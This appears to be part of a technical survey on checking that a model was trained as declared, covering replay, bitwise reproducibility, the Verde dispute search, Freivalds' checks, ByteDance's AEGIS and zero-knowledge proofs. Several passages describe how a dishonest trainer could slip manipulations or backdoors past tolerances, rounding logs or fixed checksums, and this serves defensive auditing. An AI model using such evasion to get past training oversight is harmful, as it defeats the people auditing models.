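Longer intervals save storage but give rounding errors more time to grow, so the tolerance has to be wider. The table shows the storage and replay time for the example run. The last two columns, from the tests of *OVIG* on Qwen3-4B, show the share of targeted manipulations that succeeded without failing the check.

| Steps per interval | Checkpoint storage | GPU-hours per replay | Succeeded under a weight-distance limit | Succeeded under OVIG's boundary |
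|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 TB | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1,200 TB | 0.4 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 120 TB | 4.2 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 30 TB | 17 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 6 TB | 83 | 100% | 0% |

A limit on the distance between weights gave no protection against these manipulations when intervals were 2,000 steps long. Results also varied widely between models. On the image classifier, 60 percent of manipulations succeeded with one-step intervals, and all succeeded with intervals of ten steps or more. The example model is larger than any of these and trains from scratch, so its verifier would have to measure how much error honest training produces on that model before choosing an interval.

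Using the longest intervals (2,000 steps), as OVIG's results might suggest, would divide the example run into only 50 intervals. By the sampling formula, a verifier would have to replay 22 of them for a 95 percent chance of catching a trainer that skips a tenth of them. That would take about 1,830 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for intervals of 100 steps. The longer intervals would save 114 TB of storage but require about 15 times as much replay. OVIG's own estimate of resource use doesn't have this problem because it assumes a run of one million steps, which still has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps.

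## Recomputing the whole run and narrowing a dispute to one operation

A spot check can miss an altered step because the verifier never replays it, or because the alteration is smaller than the tolerance. Full recomputation removes the first risk by replaying every step. If correct runs also produce identical bits on different machines, the verifier needs no tolerance and will find any altered step.

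Exact replay also reduces how much data the trainer has to hand over. A verifier of the example run can start from the declared initial weights, repeat the training and compare one 32-byte hash per interval with the trainer's. The hashes for the whole run total 32 KB, compared with 120 TB for the checkpoints.

But the verifier has to repeat the whole training run, which takes 4,200 GPU-hours plus any extra time needed to make the arithmetic reproducible. The verifier also needs all of the data and code, whereas for a spot check the trainer can reveal only the data in the sampled intervals. With the trainer's checkpoints, a verifier could replay all 1,000 intervals in parallel on 1,000 GPUs and finish in 4.2 hours, but the total amount of computation would be the same.

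### Identical bits on the same kind of chip

Fixing the random seeds is cheap, but it doesn't fix the order of additions. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chip company's training software, therefore describes bitwise determinism as a separate and slower mode. A bitwise reproducible run has to control several things:

- Random numbers. OPEN-1B computes each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work.
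- Data order. OPEN-1B numbers all its training sequences in one list before dividing them among the chips, so a single machine can later go through the same list.
- Additions within a chip. Deterministic kernels add partial sums in a set order, not as they arrive, which DeepSeek identifies as a typical cause of differences.
- The choice of kernel. Training software often times several kernels and picks the fastest, so it may pick a different one next time. The developers behind *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) turned this off, along with some attention optimizations, when they used deterministic training to find faulty machines.
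- Additions between machines. OPEN-1B's six machines always add their gradients as $((g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4))+(g_5+g_6)$. A single machine can play all six parts in turn and add the results in the same pattern.

AMD warns that changing the number of GPUs, the way they divide the model or the library versions can still change the results. A verifier who relies on these measures therefore needs a near copy of the trainer's setup.

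When the hardware matches, the slowdown can be very small. ByteDance measured less than 0.01 percent for SDCHunter, and DeepSeek describes its overhead as minimal. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2 percent slowdown for Megatron Core, part of Nvidia's training software.

Individual operations can slow down much more. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode lowers throughput by up to 37.9 percent with a standard attention program. Better scheduling made the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a speed loss of about 20 percent for matrix-multiplication kernels that keep the same order of operations at every batch size.

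### Identical bits on different chips

Different chips can get different results even when they add numbers in the same order. One reason is that some chips calculate $a \times b + c$ in a single operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, a chip that rounds once calculates $1.11 \times 1.11 - 1.23$ as 0.0021, while a chip that rounds twice gets 0 because it first rounds the product from 1.2321 to 1.23.

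Donaghy and colleagues had to settle many such details for OPEN-1B. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the software makes every other chip do the same. Ordinary processors divide by 3, while Nvidia's GPUs multiply by a rounded value of 1/3, so the software always multiplies.

The units that multiply matrices are harder to control because much of their arithmetic is undocumented. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed several Nvidia chips carefully chosen numbers to work out how they do this arithmetic. Chips of the A100's generation add the first eight products to the running total, then the next eight. Chips of the H100's generation add all sixteen together, after cutting off digits that are too small compared with the largest number.

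Suppose the first two products are about 1 billion and minus 1 billion, the last is 1, and the rest are zero. By these rules, the older chip cancels the two large numbers before adding the 1, so it gets 1. The newer chip cuts off the 1 before adding, so it gets 0.

Badash and colleagues used what they learned to imitate the GPUs on an ordinary processor. In their tests, the results matched the GPUs' bit for bit. The method adds no work for the trainer, since the original training can use normal GPU kernels. But multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the matrix products in one step of the example run would take about eight months, so the method is practical only for checking a very small part of a run. It also doesn't yet cover whole models.

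The other approach is to change the training itself so that all chips produce the same results, which has generally made training slower. Rhyner and colleagues list an earlier system, EasyScale, whose slowdown was below 1 percent on one kind of GPU but 236 percent across different kinds. OPEN-1B's training software was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than optimized PyTorch. Fixed-order communication added more to the slowdown as the cluster grew. Averaging the gradients took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's standard method on two machines and 3.5 times as long on six.

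Rhyner and colleagues reduce this overhead by using a property of 4-bit training. The format stores only a few values, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 6, multiplied by a scale that is a power of two, so every product is a whole multiple of some small unit. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. If the sizes of the products, measured in that unit, add up to less than this, no addition rounds and the order of the additions doesn't matter.

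On educational web text, 99.2 percent of the matrix-product outputs needed no more than these 24 bits. CertiSum checks a quick upper bound to recognize safe sums, and uses slower exact arithmetic where that check fails or would rarely succeed. Over 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model, AMD and Nvidia chips produced the same weights and optimizer state, bit for bit. With the vendors' normal software, the losses typically differed by about 1 percent and sometimes by more than 13 percent.

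Compared with similar 4-bit training without exact sums, training took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer for larger inputs and up to 77.3 percent longer for smaller ones. These timings come from one to four AMD chips, so they don't measure the slowdown on a large cluster. The savings also depend on the 4-bit format, because numbers with more digits fill the 24 bits sooner.

### Recording which way each number rounded

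Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, instead allow small differences between chips' results and remove most of them by rounding. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. The differences are usually too small to affect the rounded number.

Some results, however, lie almost exactly between two 32-bit numbers. Suppose that the rounded numbers must be whole. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the verifier gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the verifier to 3. From then on, their training runs drift apart. Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding alone didn't prevent this, so they added a log:

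1. For each output, the trainer records "down", "up" or "ignore".
2. The verifier repeats the training with the same data and random numbers, also in 64 bits.
3. If the verifier rounds up where the log contains "down", it takes the number below instead, and vice versa.
4. Both parties hash the weights at regular intervals and put the hashes in a tree.
5. If the roots of the two trees differ, the parties go down the tree to find where their weights first differed.

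The "ignore" entries are for results very close to a representable number. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the verifier gets 2.9999, both round to 3, but the trainer rounds down and the verifier rounds up. If the verifier copied the trainer's "down", it would get 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The trainer and verifier ended with identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer had to log every output because it couldn't know which ones the verifier would need.

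Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries have $3^5 = 243$ combinations and fit into one byte. After compression, the log took about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50. For GPT-2, that was less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights at every step.

This comparison would be much less favorable for the example run. The GPT-2 steps contained 512 tokens each, so the log took nearly 40 KB per token. At the same rate, the example run's log would take about 39 GB per step, or 3,900 TB in total, while checkpoints every 100 steps take 120 TB. A larger model would probably need more log space per token. The arithmetic could also be a problem, because a run that normally uses 16 bits would need 32-bit calculations, for which the H100's peak speed is roughly a fifteenth as high.

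The log also lets a trainer that knows which GPU the verifier uses choose the rounding in borderline cases and keep whichever resulting model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every candidate still comes from the correct data and settings. But the verifier should confirm that its own result is near the rounding boundary before it accepts a correction. Otherwise, a false log entry could shift any number to the next representable value.

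### Verde: two trainers and a referee

When a trainer and a verifier get different results, an outsider has to find out which one is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this without a third training run. A customer gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their results differ, a referee, who can be the customer, looks for the point where the computations diverged.

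The search for the training step works like this:

1. Each trainer sends hashes of its checkpoints.
2. The referee finds the last hash on which they agree and the next one, on which they don't.
3. Both trainers rerun the stretch in between and send hashes at shorter intervals.
4. They repeat this until the stretch is a single step.

If the trainers divide each stretch into $N$ parts, each of them reruns at most this share of the training:

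$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{1}{N^3}+\dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

That is 5.3 percent for $N = 20$ and 1 percent for $N = 100$. Hashing after every step would avoid the reruns, but it is slow for large models. For a model with 8 billion weights, hashing the weights and optimizer state took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. In OPEN-1B's training, hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21 percent of the time on six machines.

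The search then continues within the disputed step. Each trainer lists all the operations in the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update. For every operation, the list gives its type, its connections to other operations, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee first confirms that each list matches the hash the trainer had already sent for that step, so neither trainer can change its story. It then finds the first operation on which the lists differ. There are three possibilities:

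- The operation itself or its connections differ. The referee compares them with the customer's specification.
- An input differs. The referee traces it to the agreed starting checkpoint, the data or an earlier operation, all of which the trainers have already accepted.
- The inputs agree but the output differs. The referee recomputes this one operation.

Only the last case requires any real computation.

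The method works only if honest trainers always get identical bits, so Arun and colleagues built a library called RepOps, which OPEN-1B later used in an extended form. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order:

$$C_{ij} = ((A_{i1}B_{1j} + A_{i2}B_{2j}) + A_{i3}B_{3j}) + \dots$$

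The slowdown compared with ordinary PyTorch depended heavily on the model and the GPU.

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Train DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 258% |
| Train DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100 | 312% |
| Train a 1-billion-weight Llama model | T4 | 374% |
| Train a 1-billion-weight Llama model | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-weight Llama model | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

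The 67 percent figure and OPEN-1B's five- to sevenfold slowdown have different baselines. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with 32-bit PyTorch, while Donaghy and colleagues used the much faster 16-bit version. On one machine, RepOps in 16 bits was 12 times slower than 16-bit PyTorch, and Donaghy and colleagues cut the slowdown to 6.8 times by doing most matrix products in 8 bits. Large models usually train in 16 bits or fewer, so the OPEN-1B comparison is more relevant to them. Arun and colleagues' version also ran on only one GPU per trainer.

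Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers are dishonest but return different results, the referee will expose all but one and accept a wrong result. If they all return the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to investigate. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers that are unlikely to collude.

*TAO* (2025), a related system, narrows a dispute to one operation without requiring identical bits. It sets a tolerance for each operation and settles the final disputed one with a mathematical bound on rounding error or a committee vote. This avoids the slowdown of exact arithmetic, but small manipulations can again pass as rounding. However, each tolerance covers only one operation, so errors don't grow over a hundred steps.

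### The search in the example run

Suppose a dishonest trainer alters step 41,237, in interval 413 of the example run. An honest challenger reruns the training and gets a different final model. The parties agree at the start and disagree at the end, so the referee can narrow the search by repeatedly comparing their hashes at the midpoint and keeping the half where agreement turns into disagreement.

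Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 intervals, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$:

| Hash after interval | Result | Remaining intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Different | 1–500 |
| 250 | Same | 251–500 |
| 375 | Same | 376–500 |
| 437 | Different | 376–437 |
| 406 | Same | 407–437 |
| 421 | Different | 407–421 |
| 413 | Different | 407–413 |
| 409 | Same | 410–413 |
| 411 | Same | 412–413 |
| 412 | Same | 413 |

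Both parties now rerun interval 413, which takes each of them 4.2 GPU-hours, and hash every step. They then make seven more comparisons, after steps 50, 25, 37, 31, 34, 35 and 36 of the interval, and find that their results first differ at step 37.

In Verde, the parties would send all the hashes in two batches instead of repeatedly halving the disputed range. The 1,000 interval hashes total 32 KB and the 100 step hashes total 3.2 KB, so two rounds of messages are easier than 17.

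To find the operation, assume again that the model has 300 weight matrices, with three large products for each. If the chips process 16,384 tokens at a time, as OPEN-1B's did, the step has about 55,000 products, and the hashes, one for each product, take up less than 2 MB. Recomputing one product, which is about one five-billionth of the computing in the whole run, takes an H100 a few thousandths of a second. A referee who has no GPU but knows the order of additions in the GPU program could use Badash and colleagues' imitation, which would take about six minutes at the measured speed.

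### The challenger's bill

The referee's work is tiny because the challenger has already trained the whole model. A challenger who has the trainer's hashes can stop at the first mismatch, but must rerun everything to confirm that an honest run is correct.

The table shows the GPU-hours for the example run if the trainer and one challenger both use reproducible arithmetic. The slowdown figures come from other models and chips, so the totals are rough.

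| Arithmetic | Training time compared with normal | GPU-hours for each party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, matching chips | 1 to 1.02 times | 4,200–4,300 | 8,400–8,600 |
| Exact sums in 4 bits, as in Rhyner and colleagues | 1.12 to 1.61 times | 4,700–6,700 | 9,400–13,500 |
| Fixed order on many kinds of chip, as in Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2 to 6.8 times | 22,000–29,000 | 44,000–57,000 |

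The trainer must accept its share of the slowdown before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. This hardly matters on matching chips, so a customer who can rent the same hardware as the trainer has little reason to seek results that agree across different chips.

Srivastava and colleagues expect a customer to call in a verifier only after noticing something suspicious. This saves a lot of computing, but the customer may not notice a backdoor. The customer could instead recompute a random tenth of all the runs it pays for, at an average of 420 GPU-hours per run. That would catch a single altered step 10 percent of the time. Replaying 100 random intervals of every run takes the same amount of computing and is equally likely to catch a single altered step, but it would almost certainly catch a trainer who skipped a tenth of the work. Recomputing whole runs at random is therefore a poor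 substitute for spot checks, but full recomputation makes sense for a run that is already under suspicion or too important to leave partly unchecked.

Donaghy and colleagues want to split the recomputation among many volunteers, each of whom replays a few steps of OPEN-1B on their own hardware. The original training took 48 GPUs nearly 28 days, equivalent to about 3.7 years on a single GPU. Volunteers should coordinate which steps they check. If they picked steps at random, covering every step at least once would take, on average, about 12 times as many replays as there are steps. Someone also has to check that volunteers did the replays they report.

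### Errors that both runs share

Two runs can agree on every bit and both be wrong. An exact replay of Gensyn's earlier run, for example, would have reproduced its zero gradients. Exact replay still helps developers who already have a correct version to compare with. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, uses bitwise comparison of two runs to debug large training jobs.

Harmful data that the trainer declared will also pass the audit. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. But it confirms exactly which data the model trained on, so if someone later discovers a backdoor, investigators can search the declared data for its source.

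A fault in one GPU is unlikely to produce the same wrong bits on another, but both parties may use the same compromised software package or chips with the same design flaw. Arun and colleagues also warn about trainers who rent machines from the same data center. Replaying on another manufacturer's chips would expose many hardware flaws, which is one reason to accept slower cross-vendor arithmetic.

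Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model writes much of its own training text. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions in deterministic 16-bit mode, first one at a time on one GPU and then in batches of four spread over four GPUs. Seven answers changed. If a verifier gets different text, every later update will differ too. The trainer could record the text and declare it as data, but replaying only the updates would not show whether the model wrote it. To check that, the verifier must also regenerate the text exactly, as CertiSum did for all 32 answers.

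## Testing a step without repeating it: checksums and cryptographic proofs

Replaying a training step takes about as much computation as running it the first time. A verifier can do much less, because checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it, and matrix multiplications make up nearly all of a training step. As in the first section, a layer with inputs $X$ and weights $W$ computes $XW$ in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it computes $X^{\top}G$, the gradient for its weights, and $GW^{\top}$, the gradient passed to earlier layers, where $G$ is the gradient received from the next layer.

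In each case the trainer multiplies two matrices and reports the product, so the same test works for all three cases. The other operations, such as activation functions, take little enough computing that the checker can redo them. In *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), these operations took about 1.5 percent of the computing when an image classifier ran on an ordinary processor.

### Freivalds' test

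The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the test in 1977. Suppose a trainer claims that $AB = C$. The verifier then does the following:

1. It picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones, with one entry for each column of $C$.
2. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, then multiplies $A$ by the result, which gives $A(Br)$.
3. It multiplies $C$ by $r$.
4. It rejects $C$ if $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ differ.

The verifier never multiplies $A$ by $B$. Take

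$$A = \begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{bmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1,1)$, the verifier gets $Br = (11, 15)$ and $A(Br) = (41, 93)$, but $Cr = (41, 94)$, so it catches the error. With $r = (1,0)$ it misses the error, because the zero leaves out the column that contains it. There are four possible lists:

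| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

A wrong $C$ passes the check for at most half of the possible 0/1 lists $r$, even if the error was chosen to avoid detection. The difference $C - AB$ then has a nonzero entry in some column $j$. With the other entries of $r$ held fixed, switching $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes one of the sums in $(C - AB)r$ by that nonzero amount, so that sum can be zero for at most one of the two values.

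Ten rounds with fresh lists therefore have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing an error. Drawing the entries of $r$ from a larger range needs fewer rounds. Tramèr and Boneh used about a million possible values and two rounds, which lowers the chance of missing an error in a layer to about one in a trillion. In *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) drew the entries from a bell curve and proved that the chance is then zero in exact arithmetic.

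### Operations saved and time saved

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, and one round of the test takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the matrix product takes 69 billion multiplications and one round takes 50 million, so ten rounds should add only 0.7 percent.

The measured overhead is higher. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, timed ten rounds on three chips in 32-bit arithmetic, as a share of the time for the multiplication itself:

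| Matrix size $n$ | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X | Apple M5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 185% | 330% | 27.8% |
| 4,096 | 8.1% | 14.3% | 5.3% |
| 16,384 | 1.06% | 1.25% | 0.92% |
| 32,768 | 0.48% | 0.59% | not measured |

A GPU multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers spends most of its time fetching the matrix from memory. Veit therefore packed the ten lists into one narrow matrix, so that the GPU fetches the data only once. Without this change, the overhead on an H100 at $n = 4{,}096$ was 55 percent.

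Language models usually train in 16 bits, which speeds up the large multiplication much more than the test. At $n = 32{,}768$, the overhead in bfloat16 was 2.69 percent on the H100, more than five times the 32-bit figure. If the overhead stays inversely proportional to $n$, as Veit assumes, it would be about 11 percent at $n = 8{,}192$. Testing all the products in the example run would then take roughly 460 GPU-hours, compared with 4,200 for recomputing them.

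Freivalds' test also needs the matrices themselves. The example run has 300 weight matrices of about 5,800 by 5,800, and the layer outputs and slopes in one step come to about 7 TB, nearly 60 times the size of a checkpoint. A distant verifier could not download that much for every step, so the test is much more useful to software or a trusted processor next to the GPU.

### The optimizer update needs no shortcut

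In the example run, the gradient takes 400,000 times as many operations as AdamW's update, so the verifier can simply recompute the update.

The time an update takes depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Each update reads four numbers per weight and writes three, which comes to 280 GB in the example run. An H100's memory moves roughly 3 TB per second, so one update takes about a tenth of a second, and all 100,000 take less than three GPU-hours.

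Besides the weights, optimizer state and settings that any replay needs, the verifier needs the complete averaged gradient, because clipping depends on its total length. A verifier who starts from the declared initial weights can update the weights and optimizer state itself, so the trainer only has to supply the gradients. These take up 40 GB per step at 32-bit precision, or 4,000 TB for the whole run, which makes moving the data harder than doing the arithmetic, as with Freivalds' test.

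This check would detect an edit to the running averages at any step, but not a false gradient, because the new weights follow correctly from whatever gradient the trainer supplies. Adding Freivalds' test would detect a false gradient too, as long as both checks use the same gradient.

### How 16-bit numbers hide an error

In exact arithmetic, any difference between $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ proves that $C$ is wrong. On a GPU, the two products nearly always differ slightly because of rounding.

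The effect is especially large in bfloat16. Near 50, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so storing a result near 50 changes it by up to 0.125. Suppose the check adds up a row of 4,096 such entries, some positive and some negative. The rounding errors partly cancel, but the total is typically off by about 4.6, so the check could not detect a fault that changed a 50 into a 51.

Adding up the entries before the GPU rounds them solves this problem. The GPU's matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running sums in 32 bits, and round to 16 bits only when they write the result to memory. A total computed from the 32-bit sums would be off by perhaps 0.01 in this example, so an error of 1 would be easy to detect.

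Lei and colleagues tested this by adding small errors during training. With sums taken in 32 bits, they caught nearly all errors as large as a typical rounding difference. With sums of the stored bfloat16 results, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large to be caught as reliably.

Any tolerance lets some small errors through. In Veit's 32-bit tests with a single wrong entry, the check missed all errors half the size of its tolerance and caught all errors at least 1.5 times the tolerance.

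### AEGIS: checksums inside production training

Lei and colleagues built these ideas into AEGIS, the detector that ByteDance ran for 35 million GPU-hours. It checks for hardware faults in three ways.

The first is a checksum on matrix products. AEGIS always uses a list of ones for $r$, so it compares the row sums of $C$ with $A$ times the row sums of $B$. Testing a suspicious product properly means computing part of it again, which would hold up training if it happened at once. AEGIS postpones it:

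1. Right after the multiplication, AEGIS compares the two sets of sums.
2. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it saves the row with the largest difference and the inputs needed to compute that row again.
3. The GPU carries on training. When it next has to wait for data from another pipeline stage, it recomputes the saved row.
4. AEGIS compares the old and new rows bit by bit and reports a fault only if they differ.

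A GPU that made the same mistake twice would pass the last step, but all the faults Lei and colleagues observed were intermittent. The comparison also requires deterministic training, because otherwise a healthy GPU could return different bits.

AEGIS saves as little data as it can, because training already fills the GPU's memory. One of the two matrices in both the forward product and the input-gradient product holds the layer's weights, which stay in memory anyway, so AEGIS needs to save only one row of the other matrix. Both matrices in the weight-gradient product are temporary, so AEGIS saves a row of one, a column of the other, and the single entry they produce.

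The threshold doubles when a difference exceeds it and gradually falls when none does. This works because rounding differences depend on the size of the numbers in the network, which changes slowly during training.

A separate checksum covers attention. Attention computes a matrix $P$ of proportions, in which every row sums to 1. In the backward pass, the GPU computes the slope for the values as $dV = P^{\top}dO$, where $dO$ is the slope arriving from above. Because of those row sums, $dV$ and $dO$ must have the same column totals. For example,

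$$P = \begin{bmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}, \qquad dO = \begin{bmatrix}2\\4\end{bmatrix}, \qquad dV = \begin{bmatrix}3.5\\2.5\end{bmatrix}$$

and both columns sum to 6. An earlier fault that leaves a row of $P$ summing to 1.1 will usually upset the totals too, so one cheap comparison covers several operations.

The second method adds even less computation because it uses work that training already does twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. AEGIS reduces the original and recomputed results to short fingerprints and compares them. It checks only the last operation in each recomputed stretch, since an error in an earlier operation normally changes the final result too. The comparison needs no tolerance because the two results should be identical bit for bit.

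AEGIS also compares checksum differences across GPUs that do the same operation on different data. If one GPU's difference is, say, a million times the group's normal level, AEGIS issues a warning without waiting for proof.

### What AEGIS found

Comparing repeated work detected 12 of the 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and checksums and warnings detected the other six. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the faulty GPUs.

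Lei and colleagues also ran training ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. AEGIS detected all eight, though none of its methods did so alone. The chip vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two. That comparison is a little unfair to the vendor, because all eight had passed offline tests before entering the cluster.

In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86 percent, which would add 36 GPU-hours to the example run. ByteDance kept the slowdown this low by running the checksums on only a random share of the products. Checking all three kinds of product every time slowed training by 2.35 percent on average, or about 100 GPU-hours in the example run. Even that slowdown is much smaller than Veit's measurements suggest for matrices of this size. AEGIS needs only one fixed list, and it adds up the results while they are still on the chip.

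Regular replays and crash investigations revealed one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main layers that AEGIS covers. Lei and colleagues can't rule out other faulty GPUs. AEGIS also doesn't check standalone operations on individual numbers, which presumably include the AdamW update.

The comparison between GPUs produced 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from one suspicious GPU that passed offline tests. Three were probably harmless; they came from different GPUs during the first phase of training, when the numbers in the network are unusual.

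AEGIS also detected a software bug. The training software had read invalid data and then written outside its assigned memory, so repeating a computation gave a different result.

### Why a fixed checksum can't stop a cheat

A list of ones works well against broken hardware because a random fault is unlikely to leave all the sums unchanged. Someone who knows the list can arrange exactly that. In the earlier example, the trainer could report

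$$\begin{bmatrix}20&21\\42&51\end{bmatrix} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \begin{bmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{bmatrix}$$

All four entries are wrong, but the rows still sum to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72. Multiplying by a random list such as $(1,0)$ would have caught this, since it gives $(20, 42)$ instead of $(19, 43)$.

Hardware faults occasionally leave checksums unchanged. Ji and colleagues point out that a common memory fault swaps two columns of a matrix. The swap never changes the row sums, and it also preserves the column sums if the two columns have the same total.

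To stop the trainer from cheating, the verifier must choose $r$ after the trainer has committed to $C$, or keep $r$ secret. Tramèr and Boneh kept $r$ secret inside a protected processor, while an untrusted GPU next to it did the multiplications. Image classifiers ran 6 to 20 times as fast this way as they did entirely on the protected processor.

They saw no fundamental obstacle to checking training the same way, since the backward pass consists of similar products, but they left several problems open. They had converted all numbers to whole numbers to avoid rounding differences, but this is harder in training because the weights change so much in size. They had also saved work by computing $Wr$ once and reusing it, but $Wr$ can't be reused when $W$ changes at every step. If these problems were solved, a system like GOAT could test every gradient instead of recomputing a random sample.

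### What a zero-knowledge proof of a step contains

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that it did a computation correctly without showing them the weights or the data, and it doesn't require a trusted processor alongside the GPU. For one training step, the trainer would prove roughly that it has weights, an optimizer state and a batch that match published commitments, and that the declared forward pass, backward pass and update turn them into new weights that match the next commitment. If each step starts from the commitment where the previous one ended, the proofs form a chain from the initial weights to the final model.

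To build such a proof, the trainer first rewrites the whole computation as equations. This is easiest to see for AdamW. In the worked example from the first section, the optimizer divides 0.0046 by the square root of 0.0001 to get 0.46. The proof doesn't have to calculate a square root. The trainer supplies 0.01 and 0.46, and two multiplications confirm them:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001, \qquad 0.46 \times 0.01 = 0.0046$$

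Matrix products can be written as long sums of products. The trainer can prove that these sums are correct with a method called sumcheck. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer replies, which halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. As in Freivalds' test, a false result passes only if the random numbers happen not to expose the error. For functions such as the exponentials in softmax, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

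Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a great deal of computation and memory. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give two reasons in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, often 256 bits long, whereas AI chips are fast because they use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

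### From image networks to fine-tuning

Early systems proved that small image networks had been trained correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that Sun and Zhang's zkDL (2023) handled networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image network VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

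By November 2026, proofs of training steps had reached language models with 13 billion weights, but only for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains a small add-on. VeriLoRA proves one such step in two to four minutes on a single A100 GPU. VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs and can merge the proofs of many steps into one certificate.

VeriLoRA's developers say a training step takes about 1,000 times as long with its proof as without one. Xia and colleagues, who include one of those developers, measured a slowdown of 5,000 times for short texts and 11,100 times for texts of 2,048 tokens on a 7-billion-weight model.

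With a slowdown of 1,000 to 11,100 times, the example run would take between 4.2 million and 47 million GPU-hours. One GPU can train the model in 174 days without the proof, but with it, 10,000 GPUs would need between two and a half weeks and six months. These figures may well be too low, because in ordinary training the proof must also cover the gradients and updates of all 10 billion weights.

Proving only a random sample of steps would take less computation than proving every step, but still far more than replaying the same sample. Replaying one step takes 2.5 minutes on one GPU, while proving it would take between 42 and 460 GPU-hours. The extra computation makes sense only if the trainer can't show anyone the weights and data, or if many people who don't trust each other need to check the same result.

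These systems also prove a different computation from the one the GPU ran. They convert the model to whole numbers, while the GPU used floating-point numbers with their own rounding. The two versions may give almost the same result for a forward pass, but they would diverge over many training steps.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible solution, so far only in theory, using proofs in which the prover and the verifier both calculate approximately. The verifier always accepts an honest result close enough to the exact answer and almost always rejects one too far off. To prevent a cheating prover from exploiting the allowance for rounding at every stage, the tolerance for each check is chosen by working backward from the input. The precision required grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers of operations, which could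 be a problem for a computation as deep as a training run.

### Proving the loss instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid the training steps altogether. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves that a finished model reaches a stated loss on texts that an auditor chooses:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the usual next-token loss.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
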